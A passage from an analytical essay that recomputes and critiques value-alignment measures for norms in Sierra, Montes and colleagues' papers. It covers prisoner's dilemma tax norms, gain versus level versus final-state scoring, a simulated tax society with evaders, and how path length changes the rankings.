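| α random, β defects | −0.0730 / −0.0564 | 0.1112 / 0.1366 | −0.0347 | 0.2236 |

The Equation 7 column matches the published one throughout, so the main conclusion about strong supporters of equality holds for this starting point. The other three columns match only in part. Of the sixteen orderings for these four kinds of play, nine match the published ones.

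Three of the mismatches have the same cause. All four preference functions consist of ratios of winnings, and from a start at (0, 0) the one-third tax shrinks all winnings in the same proportion. The tax must therefore score the same as no tax under every function and for every kind of play, but three of the published orderings for Equation 10 rank one of the two norms above the other.

When α always cooperates, Sierra and colleagues rank no tax first, the one-third tax second and the incremental tax last, but Equation 10 gives all three norms an alignment of 0.2236. The equation scores only α's own relative gain. If R is what α keeps after a round of mutual cooperation (6, 4 or 3, depending on the norm), then α gains R whenever β cooperates and nothing otherwise. The i-th gain takes α from (i − 1) × R to i × R, so it scores R/(i × R) = 1/i, which is the same for every norm. The alignments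 would still be equal if the first round were left out to avoid dividing by zero.

Starting from (0, 0), the average in Equation 8 depends on how unequal the players become but not on which of them is ahead. It therefore gives the same alignments whether α always defects against a random β or β always defects against a random α, with the incremental tax leading by 0.025 in both cases. But Sierra and colleagues report a tie in the first case and a lead for the incremental tax only in the second.

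Neither a generous tolerance for ties nor sampling error can explain this. Sierra and colleagues treat a lead of 0.0026 under Equation 7 as a real difference, so a lead ten times as large should count as one too. With 20,000 paths, the sampling error in the Equation 7 scores is only about 0.0001.

The reported tie when both players choose at random raises a similar problem. Sierra and colleagues say that random play leads to an egalitarian society, so no norm can make a difference. α and β do have the same expected winnings, but the measure averages the inequality of individual paths, and on almost every path one of them gets ahead by luck. With Equation 7 and a start at (0, 0), the alignment is about −0.028 for both no tax and the one-third tax, and about −0.023 for the incremental tax. The incremental tax's lead is larger than the one that counts as a real difference when α always cooperates.

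### What the starting state changes

If α starts with positive wealth w, Equation 10 gives the order that Sierra and colleagues report. The i-th gain scores R/(w + i × R), which is larger when R is larger, and R, the amount α keeps from mutual cooperation, is 6 with no tax, 4 with the one-third tax and 3 with the incremental tax. With w = 10, the alignments are 0.116, 0.096 and 0.082, respectively.

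A positive start also explains the result for Equation 10 when β always defects. α then keeps 3 from mutual defection under no tax and under the incremental tax, but only 2 under the one-third tax. With w = 10, no tax and the incremental tax tie at 0.082 and the one-third tax scores 0.063, which matches the published ordering.

But the same start does not reproduce other entries. When β always cooperates and α chooses at random, Sierra and colleagues report a three-way tie for Equation 10. This is correct for a start at (0, 0), where α gains something in every round. The rounds are equally likely to come in any order, so the gain in round t is on average a fraction 1/t of everything α has won by then. The alignment is therefore (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10 = 0.2929, whatever the payoffs. If α starts with 10 instead, the alignments are 0.185 for no tax, 0.160 for the one-third tax and 0.138 for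 the incremental tax. These gaps are wider than those that produce a strict ranking when α always cooperates.

No other positive starting wealth resolves the conflict. For any positive w, the gap between no tax and the incremental tax when β always cooperates is larger than the gap between the one-third tax and the incremental tax when α always cooperates. Any tolerance large enough to make the first gap a tie would also make the second a tie.

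The ties between no tax and the one-third tax under Equation 7 also suggest that the players start at (0, 0). If both players start with 10 and β defects in five of the ten rounds against an α who always cooperates, the final inequality is 45/85 = 0.53 without a tax, 30/60 = 0.50 under the one-third tax, and 20/45 = 0.44 under the incremental tax. The one-third tax then produces less inequality than no tax because it reduces what β gains from defecting but does not apply to the initial 10.

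The printed formulas therefore cannot produce all the published orderings from one starting state and one tolerance for ties. The program may have started different runs from different states or used formulas that differ from the printed ones, or some entries may be misprints, but nobody can tell which without the scores. A reader can rely on the results for Equation 7, at least for players who start with nothing, but should recalculate the others before using them.

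The starting state can do more than break ties. Suppose that α starts with 45 and β with nothing, that α always cooperates, and that β chooses at random as before. Under Equation 7, the alignments over ten rounds are:

- No tax: +0.087
- One-third tax: +0.077
- Incremental tax: +0.059

All the alignments are now positive, and the incremental tax has gone from first place to last. The taxes, payoffs, behaviour and definition of equality are the same as before, but β now starts far behind, so β's gains from defecting mostly close the gap. Taxing those gains slows β down, and the incremental tax does so the most. If β defects five times with no tax, both end up with 75, but under the incremental tax α ends up with 60 and β with 35.

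This is a familiar feature of income taxes, which can protect people who are already rich from those who are catching up. It also means that a norm's alignment can change while the norm stays in force. A platform operator who adopts the incremental tax when everyone starts with nothing would have to recalculate its alignment from the current state once some participants have become much richer than others.

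## Counting the change, the level or the final state

Equation 7 scores changes, so it cannot give any norm a positive score when the players start out equal. Scoring states instead can give the same norms positive scores. In the papers that followed the 2019 proposal, Montes and Sierra moved from scoring changes to scoring states but kept the name "alignment", so the name now covers three quantities.

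The change, the level and the final state can all be measured using a state score g. A path runs from the initial state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to s_l, and E is the average over the permitted paths.

The gain reading scores each transition by how much the state score rises or falls. Sierra and colleagues use it in Equation 7:

Algn = E[Σ_d (g(s_d) − g(s_{d−1}))] / l

The level reading scores each transition by how good the state it reaches is. Montes and Sierra use it for equality in their 2020 paper:

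Algn = E[Σ_d g(s_d)] / l

The final-state reading scores only the last state of each path. Montes and Sierra use it in their 2021 and 2022 papers:

Algn = E[g(s_l)]

In the 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra explain that scoring only the final state considers how good things eventually are and "does not worry about how it got there". They compare this to the view of a policy-maker who sets long-term targets for a society. The 2022 paper bases the choice on consequentialism, since the final state is the ultimate consequence of the norms. This argument is weak, because everything that happens along the way is also a consequence of the norms, and the last state of a simulation is just the one where the modeller stopped. Montes and Sierra accept that one could instead score all the visited states and take the average or minimum of the scores.

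### Why the gain and the final state rank norms alike

The gain reading and the final-state reading look very different, but they usually put norms in the same order. Written out in full, the sum of the gains along one path is

(g(s₁) − g(s₀)) + (g(s₂) − g(s₁)) + … + (g(s_l) − g(s_{l−1}))

Every state between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign as the end of one step and with a minus sign as the start of the next. These terms cancel, which leaves g(s_l) − g(s₀). Averaging over the paths and dividing by the number of steps gives

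Algn (gain) = (E[g(s_l)] − E[g(s₀)]) / l

The term E[g(s_l)] is the alignment under the final-state reading. If all the norms start from the same state s₀ and run for the same number of steps l, the gain reading subtracts the constant g(s₀) from every final-state alignment and divides the result by the positive constant l, so both readings rank the norms in the same order. The relative alignment of two norms under the gain reading is then their relative alignment under the final-state reading divided by l.

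In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the state score behind Equation 7 starts at 1. When α always cooperates and β chooses at random for ten rounds, the alignment is −0.0590 without a tax and −0.0564 under the incremental tax, so the expected final scores are 0.410 and 0.436. The incremental tax scores higher under both readings, by 0.0026 under the gain reading and by 0.026 under the final-state reading.

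The two readings differ in what zero means. Under the gain reading, it means that the world ends, on average, as good as it began, while under the final-state reading the designer chooses what it means. In the 2022 paper, state scores run from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it), and zero is neutral. On this scale, a norm that lifts a society from −0.9 to −0.3 has a positive alignment under the gain reading and a negative one under the final-state reading. Two scores can differ by as much as 2, so a designer who wants gains between −1 and 1 has to halve the differences.

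The difference in scale also affects the search for good norms. Montes and Sierra search with an optimisation program, and in 2021 they recommend stopping when it finds a norm system with an alignment close to 1. Under the gain reading, a ten-step path can gain at most 1 in total, so no norm can average more than 0.1 per step and the search would never reach that threshold.

Ranking norms by gain and ranking them by final state still give the same order when the starting state is random, as long as the norm does not influence the draw. The two rankings can differ if the norms being compared start from different states. Suppose a rule on a very unequal platform raises the equality score from 0.2 to 0.5, while a rule on a fairly equal platform raises it from 0.7 to 0.8 in the same number of steps. The first rule ranks higher by gain, and the second ranks higher by final state. Neither measure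 shows how each rule would perform on the other platform.

### When the route matters

The cancellation requires a preference function that is a difference of state scores. Equation 10 instead divides α's gain by α's new total, so its average can depend on the order of the gains. Suppose α starts with nothing and ends with 9. If α wins 6 and then 3, the two steps score 6/6 = 1 and 3/9 = 0.33, an average of 0.67. If α wins 3 and then 6, the steps score 3/3 = 1 and 6/9 = 0.67, an average of 0.83.

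Any first win from zero scores 1, however large, so the average can favour the norm that leaves α poorer. A norm under which α wins 6 and then 4 leaves α with 10 and has an alignment of (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.70, whereas one under which α wins 3 and then 6 leaves α with 9 and has an alignment of 0.83.

### Scoring the state that a step reaches

The 2020 paper returns to the prisoner's dilemma, this time without taxes, and scores equality as follows:

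Prf(s, s′) = 1 − 2 × |x′ − y′| / (x′ + y′)

The fraction comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For two people, the index is |x − y| / (2(x + y)), which runs from 0 for perfect equality to ½ when one person has everything. The function rescales this range, mapping 0 to 1 and ½ to −1. It uses only x′ and y′, the players' totals after the round, so the state before the round doesn't affect the result.

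Montes and Sierra make this choice because the game begins in perfect equality, so they consider it more helpful to monitor the disparity that develops than to compare consecutive states. They add that a function of the change in the Gini index would also be possible. Their choice also avoids the 0/0 that Equation 7 produces at (0, 0), because the function never uses the starting state and at least one player receives something in every round.

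However, the function no longer expresses a preference between two states. The step from (6, 6) to (15, 6) ends equality, yet the function scores it +0.14. Equation 7 gives it −0.60. The +0.14 makes sense only as a rating of the state (15, 6), on a scale where zero means that one player has three times as much as the other.

For personal gain, the same paper gives α a score of −1 for winning nothing in a round, −1/3 for winning 3, 1/3 for winning 6 and 1 for winning 9. Montes and Sierra want this value to reflect greed, so the score depends only on the immediate gain and not on how well off α already is. This is not a level reading, because α's total is irrelevant. The four scores lie on a straight line:

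Prf(s, s′) = −1 + (2/9) × (x′ − x)

This reading measures gains, but with a shifted zero point. For a player who starts with nothing, the average over l rounds is 2/9 of the mean winnings per round, minus 1, so the order of the wins doesn't matter. Winning 3 and then 6 gives an average of zero, as does winning 6 and then 3.

Because of the shift, a round of mutual defection scores −1/3 for both players, although each gains 3. The score is zero at a gain of 4.5, the average each player earns per round when both choose at random, so −1/3 means that α did worse than that average. Taken literally as a preference, the score would mean that α would rather not have the money. The benchmark is a reasonable convention, but a different one would change the sign of some alignments even though the game stayed the same.

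A constant shift cancels when a designer compares two norms, provided that the scale stays fixed. Under the one-third tax, the possible wins are 0, 2, 4 and 6. If the designer ranked these wins again and gave them the same four scores as the untaxed wins, the tax would appear to cause α no loss. On the original scale, they score −1, −5/9, −1/9 and 1/3, which shows the loss.

### Two norms that change places

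The level reading can contradict the other two even when the norms share a starting state and a horizon. Suppose a city chooses between two rules for improving its air. The air starts with a state score of 0, and each step is a year. An early-peak rule improves the air greatly at once, but some of that improvement is lost in the fourth year. A slow-rise rule makes the air worse in the first year and better in each year after.

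| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Gain per year | Final state | Average level | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Slow rise | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.2 |

The slow-rise rule does better on the gain and the final state, while the early-peak rule does better on the average level and the minimum. People who live in the city for all four years breathe better air under the early-peak rule in every year but the last, but those who arrive at the end breathe better air under the slow-rise rule.

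The average level differs from the gain because it takes account of how long an improvement lasts. The score at any step is the starting score plus all the changes so far, so the average level can be written as

Algn (level) = E[g(s₀) + Σ_d ((l − d + 1) / l) × (g(s_d) − g(s_{d−1}))]

Over four years, a change in the first year counts in full, one in the second year counts for three quarters, and one in the last year counts for one quarter. For the early-peak rule this gives 0.8 − 0.4/4 = 0.70, as in the table. The gain reading weights all four changes equally, so an improvement in the last year counts as much as one that people have enjoyed from the beginning.

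Sierra and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that someone may want to give more weight to states in the distant future. If a designer does this by putting larger weights on later changes, a norm scores higher when it delays a lasting improvement. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 on three steps, a lasting rise of 0.6 scores 0.6 if it happens in the first step and 1.8 if it happens in the third. A designer who cares about the distant future should instead put the larger weights on the state scores, so that an early improvement that lasts still counts at every later step.

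Each reading suits a different moral question. The final state shows what a norm leaves behind, so it suits a target with a deadline, such as a pollution level a city must reach by 2040. The gain shows how much the norm improves on the starting state. It is a fairer basis for giving credit when norms have different starting states, although it favours those that start badly and have more room to improve. The average level shows how well things go while the norm is in force, and the minimum shows how bad they get.

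### Values to preserve

Promoting a value such as safety, privacy or access to drinking water often means keeping a good state rather than reaching a better one. The gain reading does not distinguish keeping a good state from keeping a bad one. In the self-driving car example from *Measuring Value Alignment*, a norm of always driving slowly keeps the car safe throughout, and its alignment with safety is zero because nothing changes. It still ranks correctly above the norm that allows fast driving, which has a negative alignment. But a norm that left a dangerous car exactly as dangerous would also score zero.

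The level reading separates these cases, but the designer has to add a starting level, because the example's scores for the two steps towards an accident, −0.2 and −0.4, fix only the differences between the states. If the safe state scores 1, the unsafe state scores 0.8 and an accident scores 0.4. The gain reading gives −0.006 for a journey that reaches an accident in the second step and stays there until step 100, and 0 for a journey that is safe throughout. The level reading gives 0.40 and 1 for the same two journeys.

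Neither the gain nor the final state can detect a temporary lapse. If the car spends 98 steps in the unsafe state and then returns to safety, its total gain is zero and its final score is 1, exactly as if it had been safe all along. For a value that must be preserved, the choice is therefore between the average level and the minimum. The average suits values for which good periods can make up for bad ones. The minimum suits values for which they cannot, and its formula is

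Algn = E[min(g(s₁), …, g(s_l))]

The formula leaves out the starting state because including it would give every norm the same score if the world starts in a worse state than any that follow.

The minimum also has weaknesses. It ignores how long a bad state lasts, so one bad day counts the same as ten equally bad years. Averaging over paths can still hide a rare disaster. If the lowest score is 0.9 on 99 paths out of 100 and −1 on the remaining one, the alignment is 0.88. Ruling out the disaster requires a floor on every path. A weaker safeguard is to report how often paths fall below that floor.

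Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024) combine such a floor with the average level in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*. Their example is a drought in which one tanker truck supplies four villages. A plan for the truck could distribute water fairly on average but at some point leave some people without enough for their basic needs. They therefore look for the plan with the highest average level among those in which every state reached scores at least a threshold τ.

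The equity score is 1 minus the Gini index of the water available per person, the floor is set at 0.7, and a program learns by trial and error where to send the truck. In the main test, the program trained without the floor averaged 0.842 but fell below 0.7 once. The program trained with the floor averaged 0.812 and never fell below 0.7. The floor lowered the average only slightly in this test, but over 1,000 random starting states, the program trained with it still fell below 0.7 in about 5.6% of steps. When a drought starts from a very unequal distribution, there may be no delivery that raises the score to 0.7 immediately.

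A floor also protects only what the state score measures. The four villages have 2,335 inhabitants, 25 of them in the smallest village. If those 25 people had no water and everyone else had equal amounts, the Gini index would be 25/2,335, or about 0.01, and the equity score would be 0.99. If all the villagers were equally short of water, the score would be 1. The threshold of 0.7 therefore doesn't secure anyone's basic needs, although those needs were the reason for having a floor. To protect them, the designer would have to put the floor on the litres available to the worst-off person.

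## A simulated tax society scored by its final state

Montes and Sierra's tax society is a fuller test of the final-state reading than the prisoner's dilemma. They first described it in 2021 and extended it in 2022. In the society, a government taxes people's wealth, pays the money back, and wants to know which rates best promote equality or fairness. Montes and Sierra also scored the society without taxes, so readers can work out how far each set of norms moves it from its starting point.

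### Two hundred agents and four norms

The society has 200 agents. Each starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100, and every amount is equally likely. Ten agents are evaders, who try to avoid every payment, and the other 190 always pay. The model ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. At each step, agents pay part of their wealth into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the government pays all of it back. Four norms control the details:

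- **Tax rates:** the percentage of their wealth that members of each group pay, from 0 to 100%.
- **Redistribution:** the share of the fund that goes to each group, whose members split it equally. The five shares add up to 100%.
- **Detection:** the probability of catching an evader at any one step. Its upper limit is 50%, to reflect how hard the job is for real tax authorities.
- **Fine:** what a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax, from 0 to 100%. Nobody can go into debt, so a payment larger than the evader's wealth takes everything the evader has.

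Montes and Sierra do not make clear whether the fine is a percentage of the evaded tax or of the evader's wealth, but their results fit a fine on the evaded tax better. They report that under their best norms for equality, switching on another norm never makes the society less equal. When there are no taxes, a fine on wealth would break this pattern because it would push evaders below everyone else.

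If the fine is a percentage of the tax, evading never costs more on average than paying. Even at the upper limits, an evader has a 50% chance of paying double and a 50% chance of paying nothing, which averages to the tax owed.

### Scores for an outside examiner

Unlike the 2019 measure, the tax society's scores do not depend on any agent's preferences. Montes and Sierra judge the rules as an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, would, by looking at everyone's wealth after ten steps. They consider this a bigger departure from the 2019 measure than scoring only the final state, because values become standards for judging legislation and no longer belong to individuals. They justify the examiner's complete access by noting that tax agencies in many countries routinely monitor income, although the scores require data on wealth, which is harder to observe.

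They present the outside examiner as part of this example, not of their general method. The later paper *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) returns the scoring to the agents. A human designer gives each agent its own version of a value, and the agents then have to agree on norms even if their versions conflict.

For equality, the examiner uses the Gini index:

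GI(s) = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2 × n² × x̄)

Here n is the number of agents, x_i is the wealth of agent i, and x̄ is the average wealth. The index is the average difference in wealth between two agents picked at random, divided by twice the average wealth. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 0.995 when one of the 200 agents owns everything. The equality score is

f(s) = 1 − 2 × GI(s)

This equals 1 minus the ratio of the average difference to the average wealth. A score of 0.95 means that two random agents' wealth differs, on average, by 5% of the average wealth.

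The highest possible Gini index for n people is 1 − 1/n, so the same formula has a different range in a small group. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023), a doctoral thesis with the same title as the paper above, reuses the formula to score equality for Alice, a fisher who competes with another fisher, Bob. With only two people, Alice's score cannot be negative unless someone makes a loss, while the formula she attributes to Bob can go down to −1. When one fisher earns three times as much as the other, Alice's formula gives +0.50 and Bob's gives −0.33. Part of the apparent disagreement about whether this outcome is good or bad for equality comes from the difference in scale.

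For fairness, the examiner looks only at the evaders:

f(s) = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1

The score is 1 if all ten evaders are in the poorest group and −1 if none are. Montes and Sierra note that the formula would need changing if there were more than 40 evaders, because the group could not hold them all.

### The best norms found

Montes and Sierra searched for good norm systems with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates. They set it to stop once a candidate scored above 0.9, so the best systems it found may not be the best possible. The table compares these systems with a baseline in which nothing changes, listing rates and shares from the poorest group to the richest.

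| | No change | Best for equality | Best for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 |
| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 |
| Detection | 0% | 44% | 45% |
| Fine | 0% | 61% | 56% |
| Equality score | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Fairness score | −0.59 | −0.28 | 0.93 |

The baseline scores are easy to check by hand. When wealth is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average wealth is 50 and two random agents differ by 33.3 on average, so the equality score is 1 − 33.3/50 = 0.33. The poorest group contains a fifth of the agents, so on average it includes two of the ten evaders, which gives a fairness score of −0.60.

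The best systems for equality and fairness have almost the same final score, 0.95 and 0.93. But the system for equality gains 0.61 over the baseline, while the one for fairness gains 1.52, about two and a half times as much, because fairness starts lower. Each system achieves more than 90% of the improvement possible for its value. Whether we use the gain or the final score matters when comparing one value with another. It doesn't matter when comparing norms for a single value, because they all start from the same kind of society and both measures then rank them alike.

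For example, the norms for equality and the norms for fairness each raise the other value's score by a similar amount. The norms for equality raise the fairness score by 0.31, from −0.59 to −0.28. On average, they put 3.6 evaders in the poorest group instead of two. The norms for fairness raise the equality score by 0.26, to 0.60. Montes and Sierra conclude from the final scores that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness partly supports equality. The final scores differ in sign because fairness starts well below zero and equality starts above it.

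Montes and Sierra described the baseline as a lack of regulation in 2021 and as a lack of change in 2022. The two are the same in their model because agents never trade with one another. If agents did trade, wealth would shift even without norms. The gain over an unchanging society would then include changes that would have happened anyway, so a designer who wanted to know what the norms contributed would also have to simulate the unregulated society.

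### Dividing the gain among the norms

Montes and Sierra measure each norm's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. They switch on the four norms one at a time and record how much each one changes the alignment. That change depends on which norms are already in force, so they average it over all 24 possible orders. In any one order, the intermediate values cancel, as they do in the gain reading, so the four changes add up to the final alignment minus the baseline alignment. The Shapley values therefore add up to the gain, not the final score. For equality, they are 0.50 for the tax rates, 0.03 for redistribution, 0.07 for detection and 0.01 for the fine, which gives a gain of 0.61, compared with a final score of 0.95.

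| Norm | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Total gain | 0.61 | 1.52 |

Montes and Sierra infer from the equality column that collecting taxes is what makes the society more equal. In their view, paying the money back in roughly equal shares moves everyone up by the same amount without narrowing the distribution.

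This explanation doesn't account for how the Gini index works. The index compares differences in wealth with the average wealth, so a tax that takes the same percentage from everyone leaves it unchanged, while giving everyone the same sum lowers it. For example, in the first step under the best norms for equality, the five groups start with average wealth of about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Excluding evaders, the averages are 8, 21, 37, 46 and 66 after the tax, and 23, 38, 51, 65 and 76 after the payout. The Gini index of these averages falls from 0.320 to 0.315 after the tax and then to 0.208 after the payout, so nearly all the improvement comes from the payout.

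Redistribution still gets only 0.03 of the credit because switching off a norm sets its numbers to their baseline values, and the baseline shares are 20% for each group. The government therefore keeps redistributing the money equally even when the redistribution norm is "absent". The 0.03 measures only how much the shares found by the search improve on equal shares, and the tax rates get the credit for everything that equal sharing achieves.

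Montes and Sierra require a baseline that leaves the society unchanged. Equal shares meet this requirement, but so would any other shares, because without taxes or fines the fund is empty. Suppose the baseline gave the whole fund to the richest group. Introducing the taxes alone would then raise the Gini index of the group averages from 0.32 to 0.46 in the first step, and redistribution would get most of the credit for reversing that increase, even though the final norms and their scores would be the same.

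Montes and Sierra acknowledge that they have no systematic way to choose a baseline. In her thesis, Montes writes that it was unclear how to represent adding or removing a norm when each norm is just a set of numbers. She also writes that a designer who adds a norm has to repeat the whole search.

An evader's path through the system helps explain the fairness column. An evader who escapes detection keeps everything while others pay, and soon reaches the top two groups, where the tax rates are 72% and 66%. But the chance of escaping detection at all ten steps is only about 0.25%. With the 56% fine, an evader caught in these groups owes 112% or 103% of their wealth and so loses all of it. Without the fine, they would lose only what honest members of the group lose. The poorest group receives just 2% of the fund, so an evader who falls into it has little chance of climbing out.

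The trap works only when detection, the fine and the uneven shares are all present, so the three have almost equal Shapley values. Montes and Sierra point out that neither the detection rate nor the fine is especially high, and conclude that the system works mainly by taking money from the groups where evaders are likely to be. That is partly right, but the fine can be moderate only because the tax is so heavy. Taxes without detection would do the opposite of what the designer wants, since only honest people would pay.

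### What the two scores miss

Under the best system for equality, most of the evaders end up as the richest people in the society. An evader has a 44% chance of paying 1.61 times the tax and otherwise pays nothing, so evaders pay on average 71% of what an honest person with the same wealth pays. If tax rates and payouts were the same for everyone, an evader's wealth would drift towards about 1.4 times an honest person's, where average payments match the payouts.

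This barely lowers the equality score because there are so few evaders. If all 190 honest agents had the same wealth and each evader had 54% more, the score would still be 0.95. The fairness score does not change either, because it counts only the evaders in the poorest group. It would be the same if the rest were just above that group. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that evaders with well above the average wealth violate our sense of a fair tax code, and that their fairness formula does not capture this.

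The best system for fairness puts an average of 9.65 of the ten evaders in the poorest group, but partly by impoverishing people who pay their taxes. In the first step, the average wealth of law-abiding people in the richest group falls from 90 to 44, while that of law-abiding people in the middle group rises from 50 to 92. Montes and Sierra observe that most law-abiding agents end up in the lower half of the original range of wealth.

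The poorest honest people may fare worst. The poorest group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members are honest. They live under the same rules that keep the evaders poor, and each receives 1/21 of what a member of the middle group gets from the fund. The fairness score could be the same whether these people had a decent income or were destitute.

The fairness score also depends only on the evaders' rank, not on how poor they are. Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, used an adapted version of the tax society to look for norms that serve several values at once. They score fairness on a different scale, but they describe the norms with the highest scores as pushing all the evaders into the poorest group. Those norms still had an equality score of 0.9999. If ten of the 200 agents were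 evaders, as in the original model, an equality score that high would mean the evaders were on average at most about 0.08% poorer than everyone else, which is hardly a punishment even if they all rank at the bottom.

Riad and colleagues also found that the reverse does not hold, since norms that produced nearly perfect equality could have much lower fairness scores. This is expected of a score based on rank, because when everyone has almost the same wealth, tiny differences decide who belongs to the poorest group. A designer could avoid the problem by comparing the average wealth of evaders with that of honest people. This comparison would show both the rich evaders under the norms for equality and the trivial punishment in the adapted model.

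Montes and Sierra call their formulas proxies. The search depends only on the score, so it cannot correct a designer's poor choice of proxy.

The tax society is a toy model whose agents make no decisions, so evaders go on evading however large the fine and however often the government catches them. Detection and fines can therefore move money but cannot deter anyone, although deterrence is a large part of their purpose in real life. High taxes cannot discourage anyone from working or saving either, and they make the society richer because money in the fund earns 5% at each step while money that people keep earns nothing. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to change once agents can decide for themselves whether to comply.

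## How the length of the paths changes the result

Montes and Sierra score the tax society after ten steps, a length they fix "for computational convenience". The original definition of alignment sets no limit on path length, but a world with cycles or endlessly growing wealth has infinitely many paths, so a simulation has to stop after some number of steps.

Every simulation with sampled paths in the group's papers from 2019 to 2022 uses ten transitions per path, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the tax society. Riad and colleagues also used ten when they adapted the tax society. None of these papers reports a result for any other length or explains the choice of ten. In 2020, Montes and Sierra mentioned paths of a single round, but only to show that their equilibrium concept then reduces to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action.

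### Why gains fade

Under the gain reading, the scores along a path add up to the final state score minus the starting one, and the formula then divides this total by the number of steps, l. If state scores run from 0 to 1, the total lies between −1 and 1, so

−1/l ≤ Algn ≤ 1/l

At a horizon of 100 steps, no norm can score above 0.01 or below −0.01, however much good or harm it does.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Suppose again that α always cooperates, β chooses at random, both start with nothing, and α judges equality by Equation 7. If β defects k times in l rounds, the final relative gap is 3k/(2l + k) without a tax and 4k/(3l + k) under the incremental tax. The table below gives the results averaged over all the paths. Its last column is the difference between the expected final gaps.

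| Rounds | No tax | Incremental tax | Advantage of the tax | Inequality the tax prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.275 | −0.268 | 0.0071 | 0.014 |
| 10 | −0.0590 | −0.0564 | 0.0026 | 0.026 |
| 100 | −0.0060 | −0.0057 | 0.0003 | 0.028 |

After one round, the norms have equal alignment because a single defection leaves α with nothing, so inequality is at its maximum whatever the tax. The tax's advantage in alignment is largest at two rounds and then shrinks, even though the tax prevents more inequality as the paths get longer. Someone who looked only at the alignments might wrongly conclude that the tax stops working in the long run.

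Scores for paths of different lengths cannot be compared. For example, the game without a tax scores −0.006 over a hundred rounds, while the game with the incremental tax scores −0.056 over ten. The untaxed game has a much better score but ends with a larger expected gap, 0.60 compared with 0.56.

Dividing by l does not change the order of two norms at the same horizon, but it can change whether they count as tied. If a designer ignores differences smaller than 0.001, the incremental tax ranks above no tax at ten rounds but ties with it at a hundred.

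The length of a step also matters, because the total change is divided by the number of steps. If a norm lowers a state score by 0.6 over two years, its alignment is −0.3 with yearly steps and −0.025 with monthly steps. A modeller can avoid this difference by dividing by years instead of steps.

The preference function in Equation 10 has no ceiling on its total, so its average falls more slowly. When β always cooperates and α plays at random, starting from zero, the average is 0.29 over ten rounds and 0.05 over a hundred. The personal-gain function that Montes and Sierra used in 2020 scores each round's winnings separately, so its expected average does not depend on the length of the path if the players' behaviour stays the same.

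### A permanent accident

Fading matters most when a norm causes lasting harm. In the self-driving car example from *Measuring Value Alignment*, the two steps towards an accident have scores of −0.2 and −0.4, while always driving slowly has a score of 0.

If nothing can undo the accident, every later step also scores 0 because the car's state doesn't change. The average is −0.3 over two steps, −0.03 over twenty and −0.003 over two hundred. The accident remains just as bad, but the longer the simulation runs, the closer the score of the norm that caused it gets to the safe norm's score.

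The level reading has the opposite tendency. With state scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.4, as before, the journey with the accident averages 0.60 over two steps and 0.42 over twenty, and approaches 0.40 as the path gets longer. Slow driving always scores 1, so its lead grows from 0.40 to almost 0.60. The level reading also depends on when the accident happens. If the car is safe for eighteen steps and has the accident in the last two, its average level over twenty steps is 0.96, but its average gain is still −0.03.

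The example in *Measuring Value Alignment* includes probabilities, but its formula doesn't use them and gives all paths equal weight. Driving fast takes a safe car to the unsafe state with probability 0.8 and an unsafe car to an accident with probability 0.6. If the car always drives fast and stays in its current state when these transitions don't occur, the expected gain per step is −0.19 over two steps and −0.03 over twenty, by which time an accident is almost certain. Driving slowly keeps a safe car safe with probability 0.9, but the example doesn't specify what happens in the remaining cases. If the car becomes unsafe in those cases, slow driving no longer scores 0.

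Since the lengths of the four paths behind the published figure of −0.22 are unknown, nobody can tell which horizon that figure belongs to.

### Rankings that reverse

A longer horizon can also change which norm ranks first. Suppose a village wants a secure food supply and chooses between open fishing and a quota. The starting state scores 0.3. Open fishing brings large catches at first but depletes the stock, while the quota cuts catches at first and lets the stock recover. Each column below shows the results if the simulation stops in the year shown.

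| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open fishing, final state | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Quota, final state | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Open fishing, gain per year | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Quota, gain per year | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Open fishing, average level | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Quota, average level | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

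In a three-year simulation, open fishing scores higher than the quota on both the gain and the final state, but in a four-year simulation the quota scores higher on both. Open fishing has the higher average level in all five years because the average includes the early catches. If both trends continued, the average levels would be equal after six years and the quota would lead after seven, so the reversal would still happen, but later than on the other two measures.

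The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. When α starts with 45 and β with nothing, the incremental tax comes last over ten rounds, but doubling the number of rounds turns the ranking upside down:

| Norm | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | +0.087 | +0.035 |
| One-third tax | +0.077 | +0.042 |
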